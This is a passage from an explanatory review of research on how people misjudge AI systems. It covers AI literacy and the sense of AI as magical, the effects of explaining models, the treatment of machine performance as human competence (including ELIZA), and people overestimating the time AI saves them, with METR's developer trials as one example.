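The researchers used two multiple-choice tests. For the first, they wrote 47 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and what the law requires, then cut these to 25 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. For the second, they had Claude and ChatGPT each write a question for each of the 17 skills in a published list of AI literacy skills, then chose the better question for each skill.

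The first study looked at 27 countries instead of individuals. It compared a score for each country's AI talent, based on such things as job titles, coursework and programming activity, with the results of a 2021 survey by the polling company Ipsos. The survey asked, for instance, whether people thought AI products made their lives easier and had more benefits than drawbacks. If one country had twice the talent score of another, the average share of people who agreed with such statements was about six percentage points lower, or about four after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income. This is the weakest of the studies for the question here, because the number of specialists in a country is a poor guide to what the survey respondents knew.

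Study 4 tested the role of seeing AI as magical, with 1,006 people who matched the United States population in age, sex, ethnicity and region. They took the 25-question test and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". They also said whether they would prefer a human or an algorithm for each of five jobs, including inventing a recipe and coming up with a funny story. On average, people who got five more questions right leaned about half a point less toward the algorithm and rated AI almost half a point less magical.

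Tully and colleagues then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the link between two measurements runs through a third. Preference for AI was about 0.10 points lower for each additional correct answer, and seeing AI as magical accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 points of that difference, well under half.

A thousand people in Study 5 took the 17-question test and answered questions about magic, awe, fear and readiness to adopt AI. They also rated AI's ability to do seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. All answers were on scales from 1 to 7.

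| What people rated | Approximate change for five more correct answers |
|---|---|
| How magical AI seems | −0.65 |
| Awe at AI | −0.70 |
| Fear of what AI will do to humanity | −0.45 |
| Readiness to adopt AI | −0.20 |
| How capable AI is | +0.35 |

People who knew less about AI found it more magical and felt more awe, but they rated it as less capable. They were also more afraid of it, but more willing to adopt it. When the researchers asked other participants about 26 tasks, from predicting how funny a joke is to hiring and firing, those who knew less again did not think AI was more capable.

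In Study 7, some of the 1,006 participants considered ten tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as feelings or opinions, and the rest considered ten tasks from the same fields that do not. In news, for example, the first group considered writing an opinion piece and the second considered checking facts and sources. People who knew less about AI were again keener to give it the tasks that seem to need human qualities, but people who knew *more* were keener to give it the other tasks. This fits the idea that a machine seems magical to people who think it is doing something only a person could do. It also means that knowing less about AI does not make people keener to use it for every kind of task.

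In these studies, people who saw AI as magical were more willing to use it, but they did not rate its capabilities higher. Those who knew least about AI rated its capabilities lowest, which counts against the simple claim that people expect too much of machines because they do not understand them.

The result doesn't show that they expected too little, because nobody compared the ratings with measured success rates. Everyone in the study may have overrated AI as a pilot, or underrated it. The result does suggest that people can be drawn to a machine without overestimating it, as the young Gell was drawn to the matchstick cathedral. Such people might spend money on AI out of awe, but the studies asked mainly about hypothetical choices, and none measured what anyone would pay.

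Downes objects in *AI Is for the Ignorant* that everything depends on how one defines AI literacy. Tully and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their two tests gave results in the same direction, as did separate analyses of the questions on technical understanding, limitations and ethics. However, a test that gives marks for knowing the rules and risks of AI may partly identify people who were already cautious.

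A more serious difficulty is that the researchers measured what people knew about AI but did not change it. People who know more about AI differ from others in many ways. In Study 3, for example, those who scored well on AI also tended to score well on history, biology, geography and literature. The link between low AI literacy and frequent use of AI remained after the researchers controlled for this, but they could not control for differences they had not measured. They warn that efforts to demystify AI may make it less appealing, but they did not test whether teaching people about AI has that effect.

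### Explaining AI to people

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to four groups in November 2024. Three groups each watched a different video of under five minutes, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. The machine video explained how a model produces text. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

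The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 across the other three groups. The machine video did not lower it, perhaps partly because people in all groups already gave very low ratings for capacities such as feeling tired. People who had watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who had seen no video (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Learning how the models work seems, if anything, to have made people like them more, contrary to the warning about demystification. However, the researchers did not ask how magical the models seemed, so they cannot say whether the video made them seem less magical.

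Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and participants saw a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of its responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that it was possible to dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was completely banned.

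Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, whichever video they watched. They agreed with it somewhat more often when it was wrong than when it was right, perhaps because the questions played on common misconceptions. The machine video helped slightly, and only when Theta visibly contradicted itself. Its viewers went along with 57 percent of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 62 percent across all four groups.

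The quiz results also offer slight evidence that people learn an AI's limits by using it. Among those who had watched the companion video, participants who took the quiz before rating the cognitive abilities of language models gave a rating of 5.41, while those who had not yet taken it gave 5.83. The difference was similar for the tool video. But there was no clear effect across all the groups together, and Theta made far more mistakes than people would usually encounter.

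A short explanation of an AI system can also make people trust it less when it is right. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, four right and four wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it, and 17 read only a brief introduction.

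| Share of suggestions that students accepted | Full explanation | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 63% | 81% |
| Incorrect suggestions | 49% | 56% |

The students who had read the explanation accepted slightly fewer wrong suggestions, though that difference could easily be due to chance, and many fewer right ones. They accepted right suggestions more often than wrong ones by 14 percentage points, compared with 25 for the other students, so they were, if anything, worse at telling good advice from bad. With only 36 students, Puppart and Aru could have missed a real benefit. But their result shows why it is not enough to ask whether an explanation makes people more sceptical, since someone who rejects everything a program suggests avoids its mistakes but also gets no use out of it.

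Hearing about AI's limitations may do more to lower people's trust in it than learning how it works. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards they reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), and their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70. But the control group's trust fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54. Both groups had heard about the limitations of AI, which may be why trust fell in both.

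Longer teaching may help more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment with 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, some of whom attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and how they fail. In a science task two days later, those who attended were better at judging whether a model's answers were correct. The school timetable determined who attended, so the two groups may have differed in their knowledge of science from the start. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of learning how the models work from that of learning how they fail.

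## Performance and competence: judging a machine as if it were a person

Newton would have drawn on what he knew of prisms and alchemy to guess what an iPhone could do. Someone who meets a chatbot today has a closer comparison in other people, because it does things that until recently only people could do. A lawyer who can write a good memo can also read a bus timetable, so it seems natural to expect the same of a program that writes a good memo.

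One of the seven mistakes Brooks lists is confusing a machine's performance with competence. *Performance* is success at one observed task, and *competence* is the ability to do the related tasks that a person who succeeded at it could also do. People infer competence from performance whenever they deal with one another, and they are usually right. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions in the visitor's own language, Brooks writes, it is worth asking them how to pay for the bus as well. People also infer a lack of competence from poor performance. If a shop assistant directs a customer to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, the assistant probably doesn't know where the bathroom fittings are either.

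### The Frisbee photograph

By 2017, programs could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". Brooks points out that a person who said the same could also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The programs could only label photographs and could not answer any of these questions.

Current models can look at the same photograph and answer all of those questions. Someone who thought AI could do this in 2017 overrated the programs of the time but would be right about today's. It still isn't safe to infer one ability from another, though. That inference works for people because they pick up related abilities together. A child who learns the word "Frisbee" has usually held and thrown one. A language model learns from enormous quantities of text and images, so it may have one ability but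 lack another that nearly always accompanies it in people.

A hypothetical example shows how judging a machine as if it were a person produces attribution errors. Suppose 99 percent of people who can write a sound legal memo can also count the objects in a picture. An observer reads a sound memo by an AI system and puts its chance of counting correctly at 99 percent. If the system counts correctly only 80 percent of the time, the observer has overestimated its chance by 19 percentage points.

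Suppose another observer first sees the same system miscount nine apples, which it might do one time in five. Very few adults who couldn't count nine apples could write a legal memo, so this observer gives the system a 2 percent chance of writing a sound one. If the system actually writes a sound one 90 percent of the time, the attribution error is −88 points.

Both observers made the same mistake about the same system. Each took a percentage that is correct for people and applied it to something that isn't a person. Opacity contributes to this mistake because an observer who can't see how the system works has to compare it with something. Even so, a list of the system's success rates at counting and at memos would have corrected them both.

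### Easy questions and hard ones

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that AI finds the same things difficult as they do. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from international mathematics tests for schools to adults online and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. The adults got 67 percent right on average and ChatGPT got 82 percent. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of both the questions that almost everyone could answer and those that hardly anyone could.

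The researchers then asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT had done. Each participant tried ten questions and gave the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions.

| Questions | Predicted for a random person | Predicted for ChatGPT | ChatGPT's approximate result |
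|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for people | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Hardest for people | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| All questions | 64% | 80% | 82% |

On average, people rated ChatGPT almost exactly right, but they overrated it by about 10 points on the easiest questions and underrated it by about 15 on the hardest.

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the mistake with a formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

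The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much someone projects human difficulty onto the machine. At 0, a person sees which tasks are actually hard for the AI, and at 1 they assume that exactly the same tasks are hard for it as for people.

The researchers also suppose that people think of mathematical ability as a single quantity. On that view, a teacher learns most about a pupil's ability from a success on a hard question or a failure on an easy one. For example, a strong pupil might get 98 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 90 percent and 20 percent right. The strong pupil is three times as likely to get a hard question right, but only slightly more likely to get an easy one right. The weak pupil is five times as likely to get an easy question wrong, but only twice as likely to get a hard one wrong.

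Participants treated ChatGPT like one of these pupils, revising their prediction for one question after seeing how it had done on another. A success on a question that 87 percent of people fail raised expectations by an estimated 13 points more than a success on one that 7 percent fail. A failure on an easy question lowered expectations by about five points more than a failure on a hard one. These revisions would be sensible with a pupil, but a question's difficulty for people barely predicted whether this version of ChatGPT would answer it correctly.

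Practice does not always correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 questions to either a person or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66 percent of the time whether the questions were easy or hard for people, while people succeeded on 78 percent of the easy questions and 23 percent of the hard ones. The best plan was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. With ten questions of each kind, this would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

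For half of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the other half, it was an anonymous "black box". In their final choice, 34 percent of those with the humanlike AI used it for everything, compared with 15 percent of those with the black box. Fifty-five percent chose the best plan with the humanlike AI, and 73 percent did with the black box. People judged the machine more accurately when it looked more opaque, apparently because it also looked less like a person. However, the researchers changed several features of its appearance at once and picked the success rates to make overuse likely, so these percentages don't show how common overuse is elsewhere.

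Comparing AI with a person can also put people off a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. Some participants saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on whether to put it in the front or the back, which is useless but still about car seats. Others saw mistakes that no attentive person would make, such as answering the same question with a brand of baby food. A different group of parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless.

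Trust fell 75 percent further among those who saw the stranger, less human mistakes. Afterwards, 39 percent of them chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over one to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the more human mistakes. Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so some who turned it down probably underrated it. The researchers also tracked who went on to use Dewey, but only roughly six people in one group and 15 in the other did.

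### Generalising from one answer to another

People may expect skill at one task to predict skill at another even more strongly in a machine than in a person. In an experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, each set about the history of art, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

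A third of the participants never learned the real scores. They expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. The rest saw the real scores after every set. Even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 of a question higher than equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 higher.

Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's would. The real scores followed almost the same pattern for both. Kelly and colleagues call this expectation a "general intelligence" bias. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seeing AI as one unified intelligence despite evidence to the contrary.

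The result complicates Brooks's explanation. If people simply judged an AI as they would a person, they would expect it to have a person's strengths and weaknesses, such as knowing a lot about paintings and little about video games. They may instead imagine a single machine that does everything about equally well. The experiment covered only trivia and can't show why people expected this.

People don't generalise from every answer, however. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw the model's answer to a different question and gave a new estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change. People infer little about a model's arithmetic, for example, from its answer to a question about a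 television comedy.

The researchers used a program to find pairs of questions that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task. People changed their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Some generalisations were reasonable but mistaken. For example, one model correctly worked out where Claire was playing after players on a football team swapped positions. This made people more confident that it could do the same for Alice, but it got Alice's position wrong.

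Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model do advanced calculus may also give it basic calculus questions, as anyone would with a human mathematician. If the user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the model gets a third of them wrong. The user of the simpler model asks it only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers.

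To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a program on the survey responses to estimate what people would expect, then compared its estimates with the answers of eight models. They scored each estimate as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the expected chance of a correct answer, y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. Someone who would use a model whenever it seemed more than 50 percent likely to be right has an α of 1. Someone who insists on 99 percent has an α of 99. After rescaling the averages to run from 0 to 1, they found that GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99 percent threshold (0.379).

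The researchers concluded that people become overconfident about the largest models. But the best score at the 99 percent threshold was only 0.392. Because wrong answers count so heavily at that threshold, both scores mean that people would have given the model a little over a 60 percent chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. The evidence that people expected too much on those questions is stronger than the evidence that they misjudged GPT-4 more than small models.

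### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A person who can tell which of two cups is fuller can do it again a minute later, or with cups of a different colour. Observers therefore tend to take one success at an easy task as proof of reliability, which can mislead them when they judge a model. Suppose a model has a 97 percent chance of reading a simple picture correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. It will get five in a row right only 86 percent of the time.

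An observer who sees one correct reading and feels certain that the next five will be correct overestimates by 14 percentage points the chance that all five will be. The model is no less accurate on the fifth try than on the first, but getting every answer in a series right is harder than getting one right.

The figure someone needs depends on their task. A person who asks a model to describe one photograph can expect it to be right, but a factory that uses it to inspect thousands a day must plan for mistakes.

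### Long answers and footnotes

People also judge whether an answer is right by how it sounds. People who can explain an answer at length usually know something about the subject, because they would otherwise struggle to write a hundred sensible words about it. But a language model can write a hundred sensible words about almost any subject.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The researchers used three models and varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. One model's long explanations typically ran to 115 words and its short ones to 34. In a third version, the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People had more confidence in answers with a short explanation than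 in answers with none, and more still in answers with a long one.

Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. In a separate experiment, people scored about 0.59 with the models' ordinary explanations. Users don't normally see the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, but these scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

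Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the model's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right 39 percent.

The researchers also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but this result may exaggerate the problem. They had deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 55 percent right. Participants who were used to a more reliable chatbot could reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions does not explain why longer explanations made people more confident.

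People's confidence fell when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's confidence more closely tracked whether the model was right. This suggests that people can judge a model fairly well without knowing how it works if its wording reliably reflects that probability.

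Citations can have a similar effect to long explanations. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people recruited at a university use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to look up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. The participants knew that chatbots make things up, but most took the presence of a link as enough evidence and did not open it. One asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and was reassured to see a link to a health service website. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to offer a course with "Thyme" in its name that taught people how to talk to someone in distress.

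Participants also tended to blame themselves when Copilot gave them a poor answer, saying that they should have written a better prompt. Users who do this learn little about what the program can't do. The interviews had only 20 participants, too few to show how common this habit is, but it could help explain why some people keep high expectations of a chatbot after many disappointments.

### ELIZA

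The *ELIZA effect* is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words resemble a person's. It is named after ELIZA, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that typed replies to sentences a user typed. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) described the program in enough detail for readers to see that it understood nothing.

Suppose the user types "I am unhappy". The program produces a reply in four steps:

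1. It looks up each word in a list of keywords and finds one that it recognises.
2. It tries the templates that belong to the keyword until one fits. One template is "I am" followed by any words at all.
3. It cuts the sentence where the template says, which leaves "unhappy".
4. It puts this into a ready-made reply, "How long have you been ...?", and types "How long have you been unhappy?"

The program would have responded to "I am purple" with "How long have you been purple?" Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" and wants to seem sympathetic. Other templates swap pronouns. One turns "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by keeping "hate" and changing "you" to "I" and "me" to "you".

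If ELIZA finds no keyword, it replies with a remark that would suit almost anything or returns to something the user said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later, she says that her father is afraid of everybody, and then types "Bullies". The program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. It had only stored an earlier sentence and brought it back, but the question sounds like the insight of a therapist who has been listening closely.

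Weizenbaum had his program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that people who feel heard defend that impression by crediting the other party with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. He also told users to talk to the program as they would to a psychiatrist, so the comparison wasn't entirely their own.

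Joseph Weizenbaum's paper on his chatbot ELIZA does not measure what users believed. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. Her request does not prove that she thought the program understood her, although people often cite it as proof. A person can want privacy while writing a diary without believing that the diary understands them.

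Weizenbaum began his 1966 paper by saying that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and an observer who had thought it intelligent says, "I could have written that". He hoped his readers would react to ELIZA this way. Turing had also thought that whether people see intelligence in a machine depends partly on their own state of mind. But Weizenbaum could explain his whole program in a few pages, which nobody can do for a language model.

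### Crediting a mind and crediting an ability

A person can think that a program understands them without expecting it to succeed at anything in particular, so they have not necessarily made an attribution error. Someone could believe that ELIZA cared about them, for example, and still not trust it to add up a bill. People also credit newborn babies with feelings while expecting very little of them, and expect a pocket calculator to be right nearly every time without thinking it has feelings.

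Some philosophers and computer scientists have defended using mental terms for machines. In his 1979 paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued that people can legitimately say a machine believes or wants something if this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Saying so is useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. People can say a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but they have little need to, because its mechanism is simple enough to describe directly. McCarthy thought such language was most useful for things whose structure people only partly know.

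The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related argument in 1971 about a chess computer. Someone could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program. An opponent who knows neither can still do well by treating it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules. Such an opponent can predict, for example, that the computer will probably take an undefended queen. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. He thought it was often the only practical way to predict a machine as complicated as a good chess computer.

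The defence is compatible with Brooks's warning, because it depends on whether the predictions come true. "It wants to win" predicts how the computer will play chess. It gives no reason to expect that the computer could teach a child to play, or that it would stop playing if the building caught fire, though we would expect both of a person who wanted to win. The intentional stance can help an observer who cannot see inside a machine, as long as they test it on each new kind of behaviour.

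People who judge an AI as if it were a person may assume too readily that it will choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the choices that the language model GPT-4o would make for a human user. The researchers scored the average prediction on a scale from 0, if it matched what people chose themselves, to 1, if it matched what the model chose. For example, if people on average would stake £40 on a gamble and the model would stake £80, a prediction of £50 would score 0.25. The predictions were substantially closer to the human choices than to the model's. The experiment tested predictions of what the model would choose, so it does not show whether people overrate how well the model performs.

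Familiarity with a chatbot does not seem to stop people from thinking it has a mind. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*. About two thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some kind of conscious experience, and those who used it more often attributed more experience to it. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether frequent use makes a chatbot seem more like a person or whether people who already see it that way enjoy using it more. It also did not test whether frequent users were worse at predicting which tasks ChatGPT would get right. They may well have been better, having seen more of its mistakes.

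Americans seem to be talking about AI more warmly than before. For their 2025 paper *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative sample over 12 months. They sorted the metaphors into 20 main types and used language models to score how humanlike, warm and competent each one made AI seem. Over the 12 months, the average score for human likeness rose by 34 percent and the score for warmth by 41 percent. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about a fifth of the differences in how much people trusted AI, and slightly less of the differences in how willing they were to adopt it. But we can't tell from a metaphor how often someone expects AI to succeed at a particular task, since a person who calls AI a friend may trust it with a secret but not trust it to prepare a tax return.

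Experiments have produced mixed results on whether making AI seem more like a person changes what people expect it to get right. People who watched the companion video by Chen, Kim and colleagues followed an AI's answers in a quiz no more often than other viewers did. But in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, participants were more likely to give the AI too many of the easy questions when it had a name and typed like a chatbot. They had to choose which of two kinds of question to give it, whereas the quiz only tested whether people agreed with its answers. A humanlike appearance may therefore affect which tasks people give an AI more than whether they believe a particular answer.

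## Short-term overvaluation: perceived gains, measured gains and share prices

*Overvaluation* is a price or perceived benefit higher than later results or measurements support. Users overvalue a tool if they think it saves more time, or improves their work more, than it does. A hospital could know exactly how often a program reads scans correctly and still pay too much for it, for instance because it did not account for the time its doctors would spend checking the results. Investors overvalue a company if they pay more for its shares than its later profits justify.

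Users can overrate an AI product without investors overvaluing the company that makes it, and vice versa. Suppose an office thinks a writing program saves each employee ten hours a month when it saves five. If five hours are still worth more than the subscription, the office will keep paying even after it discovers the mistake, and the program's maker may earn as much as its investors hoped. Conversely, users can be right that a program is excellent, yet its maker may never earn a profit because rivals sell equally good programs for less.

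### Experienced developers in early 2025

Most people who say AI saves them time have never timed the same kind of work without it. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, timed 16 software developers working with and without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

The developers worked on large open-source projects they had been contributing to for five years on average. They listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with then-recent versions of Claude.

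| For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers thought AI had reduced the time they needed by a fifth, but it had increased it by almost as much. Because there were so few participants, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent.

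Lack of technical training can't explain the error. The developers wrote software for a living, and most had used language models for tens or hundreds of hours. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were further off than the developers. The developers misjudged what AI added, but they weren't bad at judging time in general, since the tasks they expected to take longest usually did.

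One reason may be that a developer fixes each bug only once, with or without AI, and never learns how long the other way would have taken. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reviewing its work. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort. Someone who finishes a job less tired might easily believe they finished it sooner, though Becker and colleagues could not establish whether the developers were accepting slower work because it took less effort.

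The setting made it hard for AI to help, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could still speed up work on a small new project or in code the developer had never seen.

### METR's later results

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR 2026). The data covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten now took an estimated 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

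These figures alone are compatible with no effect. But METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were often missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two, so the trial missed a time saving of 90 percent on each of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

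METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. The first trial's results are out of date as evidence about the tools, but they are still good evidence that experts can misjudge what a tool does for them.

Since developers no longer wanted to work without AI, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, and reported the results in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. When asked in three different ways how much AI had increased the *value* of their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it tempting to do things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher may build an interactive display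 of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may not improve the project much.

METR doubted even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample may also have favoured enthusiasts, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

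The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, because nobody had to pay and employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. But it suggests how people who overestimate the time AI saves them could end up overpaying for it.

### Help with adding two numbers

People also overestimate the help they get from AI with tasks that anyone can do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people in the United States on short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or writing a thank-you message. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with the chatbot GPT-4o.

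| Average time per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people with the chatbot took ten seconds longer than people without it.

Opacity has little to do with this mistake. People predicted their own unaided speed quite well, and the chatbot could certainly add 27 and 56. They seem to have left out the time they would spend using the chatbot. On average, they took 48.7 seconds to write their instructions and 37.6 seconds to read and use the reply, which together made up practically the whole time. A more capable model would have saved them very little, since they would still have had to type their instructions. When Yu and colleagues asked about help from another, highly intelligent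 participant instead, people expected to save less time, only about 11 seconds.

Using the chatbot did not correct the error. In the third experiment, some participants had to do two tasks with it and others did two tasks alone. All then chose how to do two more easy tasks. Those who had just used the chatbot chose it 44.5 percent of the time, while the others chose it 27.7 percent of the time. The chatbot group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. This might only reflect a habit formed in a few minutes. Paid survey participants also have less reason to hurry than people with a deadline, and the experiment did not test work that takes a person an afternoon but that AI could do in five minutes.

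Overrating AI can do more than waste a few seconds if it changes how people work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to show that a better AI system can lead to worse results when its users overrate it. Suppose a lawyer who uses an AI program has ten hours, spends two on each of five contracts, and gets 90 percent of them right, or 4.5 on average. When a better program arrives, the lawyer thinks it hardly needs checking, takes on ten contracts at an hour each, and gets only 40 percent right, or 4. A colleague who underrates the new program keeps spending two hours on each of five contracts and gets 95 percent right, or 4.75. These invented numbers follow the pattern in the model, in which underrating AI slows the gains from better systems and overrating it can reverse them. Qi and Wang did not test the model on real workers.

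### Buyers who know they cannot judge

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, argued that buyers who know they cannot tell good products from bad ones will offer less. This gives a reason to expect people to underpay, rather than overpay, for what they do not understand.

George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars, where the owner knows whether the car is any good and the buyer does not. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between zero and £20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of £10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth £5,000 to its owner and £7,500 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer will pay £10,000. If the price drops to £7,500, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only £5,625 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every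 price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

A school choosing between ten tutoring programs is in a similar position if it cannot tell which work. It should offer a price that suits an average program, which may be too little for the maker of the best one. By this argument, opacity pushes the price of good AI below what it is worth.

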